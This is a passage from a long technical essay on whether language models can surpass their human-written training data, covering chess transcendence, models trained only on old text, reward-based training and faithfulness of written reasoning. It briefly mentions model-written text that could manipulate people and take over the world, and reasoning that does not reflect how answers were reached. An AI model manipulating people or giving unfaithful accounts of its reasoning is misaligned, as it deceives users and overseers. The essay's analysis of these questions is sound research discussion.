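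H(Y | X) − (1 − β) · I(Y; Z | X) + penalties for poor fit

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the strategy gives about the solution beyond what the problem already gives, and β sets how strongly training discourages such information. In the standard version β is 1, so the information term disappears. Lowering β brings it back, but in their experiments this alone did not make the hidden variable track the strategy.

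They address this by concentrating on the tokens that the original model predicts least accurately. Suppose the problem is to add 3, 7, 2 and 8. Someone working from left to right writes 3 + 7 = 10, then 10 + 2 = 12, then 12 + 8 = 20. Someone adding in pairs also starts with 3 + 7 = 10, but continues with 2 + 8 = 10 and 10 + 10 = 20. The start of the second step is hard to predict without knowing the strategy, but most of what follows is simple arithmetic. The new objective gives more weight to such points and measures improvement relative to the original model's errors.

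Altabaa and Lafferty used six kinds of task, including sorting numbers and solving equations, with three strategies for each. They trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions, then added the hidden variable z without revealing which strategy any solution used. They then took a value of z from one problem and checked whether the model followed the same strategy when they reused it on another problem of the same kind. The solutions remained valid with both objectives, but z did not track the strategy with the standard objective, while the same z usually led to the same strategy with the new one. Giving more weight to the easy tokens instead made the results worse.

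This shows that hidden strategies can be recovered under favourable conditions. Every solution in the test showed its strategy in the written steps, and the theory behind the method assumes that solutions do this. The bare answer "324" does not. The guarantee also requires the true division into strategies to score better than every substantially different one, after allowing for complexity. Nobody has shown this for human writing, where the simplest explanation of a decision may be false. Ruan and colleagues start from readable examples, which helps keep the thoughts their method infers from being empty. But nothing in the method favours the author's own thoughts over others that predict the text equally well.

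### Written reasoning and the process behind it

Authors who do explain their reasoning may be wrong about it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose from four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A model trained on their explanations would learn how people justify their choices, which would help it predict what they will say, but it could miss what influenced those choices.

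Similar problems arise with the reasoning that AI models write. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps affect later ones. They used solutions that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote to school mathematics problems. Both models have had training well beyond text prediction. The researchers removed one sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. Eighty people then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences had influenced a given one.

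The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. They were right 38% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 21% of the time on Qwen-3's, which is below chance. Agreement among participants was only a weak sign that an answer was right. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right 40% of the time according to the body of the paper, or 42% according to its abstract.

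In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence says that each sprint is 60 metres. The sentence that influenced it was the one in which the model decided to break the problem down step by step, although many readers would expect it to be the earlier sentence that gives the distance. The distance was also in the original problem, so the model could still find it after the researchers removed the sentence that repeated it. The test therefore measures which sentences the model could not do without, but a sentence can matter even if another source could replace it. The result still shows that a natural reading of written reasoning can be a poor guide to how the model uses it.

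Yudkowsky's other premise, that words are traces of thoughts and not the thoughts themselves, therefore still stands. The gains from inferred thoughts do not refute it, because the tests measured only whether those thoughts were useful, not whether anyone had ever had them.

### Reasoning that people seldom write

Reasoning that appears only rarely in text can be enough for a model to learn from if it later gets feedback. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) examines this with the parity problem, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so a quick impression of the string doesn't help, but counting through it one digit at a time is easy. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on data in which long, step-by-step solutions were rare. With strings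 of 50 digits, text prediction alone left accuracy at about 50%, no better than guessing. When training switched to rewarding correct final answers, accuracy began to rise immediately and the solutions grew longer. The experiment required both a few written examples of the method and an answer that a program could check.

Reporting bias can hide most failed attempts. Suppose 100 teams try a method and ten succeed. If eight of the successful teams and nine of the other 90 write about it, the method appears to work in 8 of 17 cases, or 47%, when the true rate is 10%. A model can correct for this only if it can estimate how many failures go unreported. Abandoned drafts, forum threads and software revision histories help because they often preserve mistakes. Such records are much more common for programming than for diplomacy, so a model may learn more from text about when to abandon code than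 about when to abandon a negotiation.

Judgement under pressure may never have been in words. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed a fire lieutenant who had ordered his crew out of a house shortly before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement that the lieutenant did not know existed, and he credited a sixth sense. When Klein questioned him, he recalled, among other things, that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. Careful interviews can turn this kind of judgement into text, but very few decisions are studied this way. Inferring the missing thoughts is also harder here, because Ruan and colleagues represent thoughts as prose, which suits a derivation better than a feeling that something is wrong.

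Secret deliberation is a different problem, because writers may choose their words to make readers infer the wrong reasoning. In October 1962 President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, and his advisers denied for years that there had been a deal. A model trained on American accounts from the 1960s could easily have concluded that firmness alone had made the Soviet Union back down. More thinking about the same accounts might have strengthened that conclusion, since it explained them well. Kennedy had secretly recorded many of his meetings, and historians later published transcripts, so a model trained today can read much of what his advisers said to one another. For an ongoing conflict, the equivalent records are usually still secret.

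## Whether a model can surpass the people whose text it learned from

A model that perfectly recovered an author's reasoning would also recover the author's mistakes. Imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert's demonstrations, has the same problem. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a performance "ceiling". If the expert sometimes chooses badly, an algorithm that treats every choice as correct will choose badly too, even if it copies perfectly. The imitation ceiling is the same idea applied to language models, namely that a system trained on human output cannot exceed the ability of the humans who produced it.

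### Texts that are harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model's abilities are not capped at those of the people whose text it learned from. Many of his examples are texts that are easy to write but hard to predict.

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, as in "8633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list only had to choose the primes and multiply them. But the product comes first, so a model predicting the text from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict the next number. If the primes have 300 digits each, guessing at random among all such primes gives a loss of nearly 1,000 bits. A predictor that could factor the product would have a loss of at most 1 bit, from not knowing which prime comes first. Yudkowsky accepts that no GPT will be able to factor such products when the primes are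 large.

Hashes work in a similar way. A hash function scrambles a piece of text into a string of characters, and a good one is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can make a list of hashes, each followed by the original text, but predicting the text from its hash requires reversing the function.

Predicting ordinary text can also be harder than writing it. Scientists writing a paper's results section report what the experiment showed, but a model that has read only the methods has to predict it. News reports may describe events that nobody was clever enough to foresee. A person can spend an hour on a verse, while a model has a fixed amount of computation to predict each token.

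Human error is the example most relevant to the imitation ceiling. People make mistakes without trying, but a predictor has to work out which mistakes a particular person will make. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows someone so well that she can play them with all their errors. She can do this without being prone to those errors herself. Noticing attacks by knights, for instance, helps in imitating a chess player who overlooks them.

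The mathematics of the training objective supports him up to a point. If p is the true distribution of continuations and q is the model's, the average loss is

H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

The first term is the unpredictability that no predictor can remove. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when the two are equal. Neither term refers to human ability, so text prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model has surpassed the people who wrote the text.

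The benefit may be very small, however. A skill that saves 5 bits on one token in a million lowers the average loss by only 0.000005 bits per token. A network of limited size might reduce its loss more by learning something common and mundane.

### What the critics dispute

Yudkowsky went further, calling it "naked mathematical truth" that a GPT's task is harder than being an actual human, and inferring that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. In the LessWrong discussion thread *GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors*, readers criticized this argument in detail.

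One critic called it a "type error" to compare the difficulty of predicting text with that of being human. Part of what a brain does is predict its own sensory input, and predicting the signal from every light-sensitive cell in a retina perfectly would be as hard as predicting internet text perfectly. The two tasks can be compared only if each has a standard of performance. Even then it is unclear which is harder, since people cannot predict text as well as GPT-4 does and GPT-4 could not do everything people do. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to answer people who think that imitating human text cannot make a system smarter than the text. He agreed that the more abstract claim about the two tasks is false.

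A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that the essay shows only that the training task is prediction, while its title makes a claim about the trained model. The reviewer added that a harder task gives no particular reason to expect a different kind of mind. A different task might, but the essay's argument is mostly about difficulty. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the narrower conclusion about the training objective.

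Other readers doubted that the conclusion matters in practice. A loss function can reward factoring without any network learning to factor. One commenter saw no reason to think that networks of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, would ever predict well enough to be dangerous, and said it was up to Yudkowsky to make this plausible. Another replied that Yudkowsky had not predicted that networks would become near-perfect predictors, and that a system could be dangerous long before it could reverse a hash.

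A further objection, which a commenter attributed to LeCun, is about errors that build up. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, but when it writes, it has to continue its own. If each token has an independent chance e of being a mistake that ruins everything after it, a text of n tokens comes out sound with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.1%, this is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and under 1% for 5,000. In the commenter's example, ChatGPT writes in its chess commentary that the queen is gone when it is still on the board, then chooses moves as if that were true. But the formula assumes that no mistake is corrected. As another reader replied, people also write false things and then notice and correct them. The commenter had found that the ChatGPT of 2023 rarely did so, even when asked whether its move was legal, but that finding applies only to one model and its training.

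### The model and the characters it writes

Even a model that can predict text better than any person may still write like an ordinary person. If the first half of an essay is muddled, the most probable second half is muddled too. One participant in the thread observed that text that could manipulate people and take over the world would count as a prediction error, because nobody whose writing the model learned from would have written it.

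*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a model trained by prediction to the laws of physics, and the characters in its output to things that obey those laws. The prompt sets the starting conditions, and each new token moves the simulation one step forward. On this view, the same model can continue the words of an expert or a fool without being either. A commenter in *GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors* explained that this means the model has learned how texts tend to develop, not that it simulates a person's brain in detail.

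If a stands for the kind of author, the model's prediction can be written as

p(next token | text) = Σ_a p(a | text) · p(next token | a, text)

If a chess game opens so badly that the model assigns a 90% probability to the players being weak rather than strong, its next move will usually be one a weak player would make, whatever else it has learned about chess. Consistent with this, Karvonen's chess network played better when he changed its internal estimate of the players' skill.

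According to janus, what can be learned from a dataset is limited by "the conditional structure of the universe" behind all its texts rather than by its most capable author, though the knowledge may be hard to extract. Janus and Yudkowsky therefore differ little on whether imitating people limits a model to their abilities. They disagree more about what happens inside the model. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears someone make up three nonsense words and assigns a 20% probability to the correct fourth word, "mongo". He thinks most of the work would be inferring exactly who is speaking, and that this would be harder than being the speaker.

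Getting superhuman writing from a simulator is difficult because the training text contains no superhuman authors. If a user begins a document with "The following proof is by the greatest mathematician of the year 2150", an accurate predictor would continue as a novelist does, with something that only sounds like a great proof, because the documents that start this way are fiction. Later training on ratings or outcomes can change what the model writes.

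### Chess models that beat their sources

A simpler change is to alter how the model picks its tokens. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They use "transcendence" for cases in which a model gets a higher average reward than every one of the experts it learned from:

R(model) > max R(expert i)

This is a weaker standard than superhuman, since the experts need not be good.

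The researchers trained three networks on human games drawn from about a billion on the chess site Lichess. The first learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each network had 50 million parameters and, like Karvonen's, learned only to predict the next character in the record of a game. The record included the result but not the players' ratings.

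A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely options. At temperature τ, the usual formula for the probability of choosing move y is

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ_z p(z)^(1/τ)

Suppose the model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 1, it plays them at those rates. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 66%, 24% and 11%, and at 0.1 it plays the first move more than 99% of the time.

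Whether a model can surpass the players it learned from depends on how their mistakes are distributed. If each player finds the best move 60% of the time and their errors scatter over many other moves, the best move is always the most likely one. A model that always plays the most likely move is then right every time and beats every player it learned from. But if 60% of players share the same mistake, such a model makes that mistake every time and does worse than the 40% who avoid it.

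Zhang and colleagues prove that a model needs a low temperature to outperform the best player it learned from. This proof uses their simplest assumptions, where all the players face the same positions equally often. At a temperature of 1, the model's play is the average of the players', so its reward is their average reward, which cannot exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. Even a model trained on one player will outperform that player at low temperature if the player knows the best move but sometimes picks at random.

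To rate the networks, the researchers had each play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, well above every player in their data. The best humans are more than a thousand points stronger than that.

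Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move by the network limited to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance from 37.8% to just under 40%, but in some positions the gain was over 5 percentage points. The network also chose the move Stockfish rated best 30% of the time, up from 23%. We would expect this pattern if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves but occasionally make serious mistakes, and different players make different mistakes.

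The third network, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because its data was less varied. In common positions, players in this group chose more similar moves than players in the lower groups did. Random errors may roughly account for the difference between a 1000 player and a 1500 player, but they do not account for the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. The other two networks also ended up at around 1500, so this may also be about as well as a network of this size and training can play, whoever it learns from.

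Voting does not fully explain the result either. After about the fifteenth move, nearly every position is new, so the data contains no moves that other players made from it. The network has to treat the position as similar to others from its training, which it can do only because it has learned something general about chess. Zhang and colleagues caution, however, that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

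### Combining what different people know

A year later, several of the same researchers studied two other ways a model can surpass its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect in chess skill denoising and adds skill selection and skill generalization. The researchers tested all three with facts about invented people and places, so that no model could know the answers beforehand. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs, and language models learned to predict the text.

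In the denoising experiment, the experts' mistakes were independent. GPT-2, a small model, was trained on text from 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right. It answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'.

Selection can work even where most people share a misconception, provided that those who know a subject write about it more than those who do not. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time about medicine and 50% about law, and a lawyer is the reverse. Each averages 70% on a test that covers both equally. If the doctor writes 80% of the medical text and the lawyer 80% of the legal text, a model that simply reproduces the mixture is right

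0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

of the time in both fields. It beats both of them without any change in temperature. Zhang's proof does not rule this out, because it assumed that every expert faces every question equally often. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that such a gain requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well an expert does on a question and g is the share of the text on it that the expert wrote. In their experiments, models reached almost perfect accuracy with enough experts, although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

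Generalization, which means answering a question that no single expert can, was much harder. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, so saying where the company's founder was born requires both facts. A model with a billion parameters had learned almost all the separate facts and had seen 80,000 examples of such combinations within one expert's knowledge, but it correctly answered only 34% of the questions that required facts from different experts. A simple guessing rule got 20% right. Varying the wording of the separate facts raised the model's score to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, such as the founder's name, it got more than 60% right.

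These effects probably explain much of the breadth of language models, since they are trained on more medicine, law and history than any person has read. Selection and generalization look more useful for strategy than denoising does, because strategists trained in the same tradition tend to make the same mistakes. Before the First World War, many European officers expected rapid attacks to win a war quickly, and a majority vote of their writings would have reproduced this belief. A model might have done better by combining the few dissenters' views with reports from recent wars in which trenches and machine guns had stopped attacks.

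Abreu and colleagues leave out a further possibility, which they call skill discovery. All three effects reuse what somebody already knew, so they could not produce a strategy that nobody has thought of and that does not follow from combining known facts.

### Why modern models cannot be tested on old discoveries

One way to test whether a model can make discoveries is to see if it can find something that people found only later. Modern models are poor subjects for this test because their training text usually includes the later discovery.

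*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates the problem with a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, whose training went beyond text prediction. In five cases, three from history and two made up, the model had to pick the real reinterpretation of the evidence from two explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's older aether theory. It was right 87% of the time when the questions used the usual names, but 48% when neutral labels replaced them, which is no better than guessing. Relativity was an exception. The model scored 100% on it with either set of names, because the theory's characteristic formula identifies it under any label.

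Telling a modern model to forget does not work reliably either. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models instructed to answer as if they knew nothing after a certain date. On multiple-choice questions where later events affected the answer only indirectly, GPT-4o gave the answer that fitted the date about half the time. Asking it to think step by step reduced this to 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought up more of what it was meant to ignore. The best of the paper's new prompts raised the score to 66%.

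### Models that have read only old text

The cleaner method is to train a model from scratch on text published before a certain date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of the text came from books in Harvard's library, and training made about two and a half passes through it.

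To turn the model into a chatbot without adding modern ideas, the researchers trained it further on answers built from the words of old documents and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the first thousand questions for these answers, and people checked them for knowledge from a later period.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Modern models played a larger part in its later training. Claude Sonnet judged its answers, and Claude Opus took part in the conversations it learned from. After this training, an earlier version answered in lists, like a modern web page.

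Both teams measured how poorly the models predicted descriptions of events, using loss in bits per byte of text. The loss was higher for events after the training text's cutoff date, and for talkie the rise was especially marked in the 1950s and 1960s. A modern model that Luo and colleagues tested had no higher loss for later events than for earlier ones. The test is useful for checking the cutoff but is only a rough measure of foresight, because unfamiliar words and names also raise the loss.

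Luo and colleagues then asked several models about 1,744 events, some before each model's cutoff and some after it. The strict score required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The looser score, in brackets, didn't require the year.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |
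| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |

These figures are for versions trained to answer questions. Before that training, talkie's strict score was 2.9%. Some of the improvement presumably came from learning to answer instead of continuing the text, which would be another case of a model containing more knowledge than its predictions show. Some may also have come from the modern models that helped train it.

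The low scores for later events are weaker evidence against leaks than they seem, because a model that recalls only 6% of what it was supposed to learn could contain a good deal of later text without showing it. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications. These volumes passed the filter because the library catalogue listed them under the year their series began. Later text can also enter through new introductions or footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues found that talkie could produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

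The name GPT-1900 is also misleading for some versions. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version "includes some post-1900 data", which this separate version avoids. Another card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, states that the physics training used texts from before 1905. Lorentz published an important forerunner of special relativity in 1904, so those few years matter a great deal when testing whether the model can discover the theory. The first card also lists a final stage called "discovery RL" (reinforcement learning), so a success after that stage would not show what text prediction alone can do.

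### How close they have come to a discovery

Neither Luo and colleagues nor Levine and colleagues report that their models made a discovery that people made only later. The nearest result comes from Levine and colleagues, who showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language that appeared in 1991, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, and larger models solved slightly more.

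Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting one, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that talkie had some grasp of how one operation can undo another, though the result falls far short of inventing a programming language.

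An attempt with older astronomy was even less successful. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) trained a model with 110 million parameters on about 30 million tokens of text in which the Earth stands still at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally produced phrases close to the idea that the Earth moves, but could not sustain an argument for it. A version without the extra training on Earth-centred astronomy produced such phrases more often. The phrases were probably chance recombinations of words, since a discovery would have needed a coherent argument over several sentences.

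Fluent answers from such models are not a sign of insight. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model that explains the internet in the language Qing dynasty officials used for manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin through Zhou dynasty rules for ritual jade. A reader who already knows about a later invention could easily find hints of it in prose like this.

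We can learn little about the limits of text from these failures, because the models are weak. Old text is scarce, and scanning software garbles much of it. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text that people had typed out, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a fairer test, but it would still be far behind the best models of 2026.

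### The relativity test

Levine and colleagues attribute the best-known version of the test to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He asked whether a model whose knowledge ended in 1911 could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose the same kind of test for known scientific breakthroughs in general and deliberately leave the technical details open.

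The cutoff date could change what the test measures. In 1907 Einstein published one of his main starting points, the idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and he developed it further in a 1911 paper. A model trained on everything in print by the end of 1911 would have both papers in its training text, while a model whose text stopped in 1906 would have to come up with the idea itself. Both papers were in German, so a model trained only on English might miss them even with the later cutoff.

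*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper by Zahavy of Google DeepMind, accepts that language models can derive consequences from assumptions and find patterns in data, but denies that they can invent a new kind of cause to explain a surprising fact. It argues that Einstein did this by imagining physical experiences, which text cannot supply. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. On that view, a model that arrived at the theory from text up to 1911 might have derived it without inventing the assumptions behind it.

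The argument may be right about how Einstein worked, but it does not show that his way was the only one. His thought experiments are easy to put into words, and old books contain many descriptions of falling. Experiments had also shown with great precision that bodies of different materials fall at the same rate, and a model could learn this from text and look for an explanation.

A positive result would be hard to interpret too. General relativity became world news in 1919, so a single misdated volume in the training data could contain the answer. The wording of the questions could also give hints. Examiners who know the answer and allow thousands of attempts might pick out a lucky one that the model rated no higher than the rest. Einstein had to recognise the right theory without an examiner. In November 1915 he calculated that his equations accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit of about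 43 seconds of arc per century, which Newton's theory had left unexplained.

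## Learning from checked outcomes instead of human words

Einstein could check his equations against the orbit of Mercury without asking anyone's opinion. Outcome training similarly rewards a language model's attempts when they pass a check, so the model can learn from solutions that no person has written.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

A widely used form of outcome training, called GRPO, repeats these steps:

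1. The model writes a group of attempts at a problem, for example eight.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group by calculating A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if A is positive and less probable if it is negative. The larger A is, the bigger the change.

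If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A is then about 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in about 15% of groups of eight attempts. With a 0.01% chance, it does so in fewer than one group in a thousand. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this shortage of rewards is especially severe when the subject or the style of reasoning is new to the model.

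Checking whether an attempt succeeded gives at most 1 bit of information, and only about 0.14 bits on average if the model succeeds 2% of the time. Text prediction corrects the model after every token, but those corrections are based on what a person wrote, not on whether an attempt worked.

The source of the new information depends on the check. If a program compares the model's answer with one from a textbook, a person supplied the answer, although the model had to work out how to reach it. If the program runs code, the result may be something nobody knew. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof, can check proposed solutions to unsolved problems. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so Lean adds no facts about the world, but it reliably separates proofs from plausible mistakes. If a model with this training proves a new theorem, that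 shows what a system that works in text can achieve, but not that human text contained everything the system needed.

When training checks only the final answer, the reasoning behind it can be poor. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how clearly a model's written reasoning pointed to its answer and how much it influenced that answer. On tasks where both measures were low at the end of training, a model trained without any written reasoning improved about as much as one trained with it. Lean avoids this problem because it checks the steps as well as the conclusion.

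### New abilities or easier access to old ones

Researchers disagree about whether outcome training creates abilities or mostly brings out those that text prediction left in the model. Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Its score on a single attempt would give little sign of this.

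Outcome training can raise a model's pass@1, the share of problems it solves in one attempt, while lowering its pass@100, the share it solves at least once in 100 attempts. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt. After training, it solves half the problems 80% of the time and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 2% to 40%, but its pass@100 has fallen from 87% to 50%.

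*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing them before and after outcome training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The mathematics experiments started from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a LLaMA-3.1 model with 8 billion. These base models had been trained to predict text but had not had outcome training, though some of the mathematical text Qwen2.5 learned from was written by earlier models.

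The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a collection of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts at each. In another experiment, the success rate for a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

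Lucky guesses do not explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read one base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because a solution has to pass a set of tests. The base models also gave a fairly high probability to solutions that the trained models wrote, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. They concluded that a base model's abilities limit what current outcome training can achieve. By contrast, a model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions did better than its base model however many attempts each had.

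If this is right, a model trained to predict text has much more mathematical ability than its usual answers show. That suggests the written record is more informative than it seemed, but also that outcome training cannot take a model far beyond that record.

However, these experiments cannot detect solutions that the base model produces only very rarely. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the chance on each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem 21% of the time. Training has then made the problem solvable in practice by improving steps the model could already sometimes do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that outcome training builds complex abilities this way.

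Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) argued that it does. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), *ProRL* claims that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. The 2026 study examines the question using artificial data generated by known rules, so the researchers can check every step a model writes and know exactly what its original training contained.

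*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to new abilities is the lack of successful attempts at the hardest problems, and that a curriculum leading up to those problems can overcome it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) looks for the source of RL's gains on hard competition problems by intervening in a base model's work. Its subtitle attributes them to "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". If a few choices decide whether a long solution succeeds, a small change in the model's probabilities can have a large effect on its results.

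*Primitives and Paths* (November 2026) suggests that the answer to the dispute depends on what the base model can already do. It cites an earlier experiment in which the base model had the separate skills for a task but had never seen them combined. Outcome training taught it combinations that also worked on new tasks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, finds that training mostly improves reliability where the base model already succeeds but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Both camps could therefore be right about the problems they tested. A series of small extensions might also make a model much more capable than it was at the start, provided that each stage produces enough successes to learn from.

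### The case for learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that learning from experience, meaning the results of a system's own actions, will become far more important than human writing and will be the main way new AI systems become superhuman. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that human data cannot contain discoveries people have not made, and that a system that judges ideas only by human opinion may inherit human errors. For example, a model trained on the thought of three centuries ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms and needed experiments to get beyond them.

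Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more by attempting proofs and checking the results.

Sutton is more critical of language models themselves. *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) reports that he showed a video of an infant crawling and examining toys in a 2025 lecture. He argued that people create new knowledge through this kind of experience and that models trained on human text and images cannot. A model that learns only by predicting text can learn what people write about a falling cup, but it never tests those claims by dropping one.

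The usual reply is that a system learns very little from experience without some guidance on what to try. AlphaZero could start from random moves because even a random game of Go ends with a winner, whereas random text almost never ends in a proof. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of randomly generating a particular line of ten tokens is 1 in 10⁵⁰. A model trained on mathematical text will often write something sensible, and sometimes something correct, so outcome training has some successes to reinforce.

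AlphaProof's history supports this reply as well as Silver and Sutton's argument, since the system needed human proofs before its own attempts became useful. Sutton's criticism applies most clearly to a model trained only to predict text. The leading models of 2026 have also learned from the results of many attempts, but developers generally stop adjusting the models' weights before release, so the models do not learn from daily use the way an infant learns from experience.

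### What models have achieved in mathematics

Answers in mathematics can be checked unusually reliably, and progress there has been fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult problems with known answers. According to QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, the best model scored about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50.

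Open problems are a better test of whether a model can go beyond what people have written, because there is no solution to remember. But when AI companies announce that a model has solved one, they rarely say how many others it failed to solve, what the attempts cost or how much people helped. Adamczewski and Bloom addressed this in *FrontierMath Erdős* by choosing the problems in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He chose only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it.

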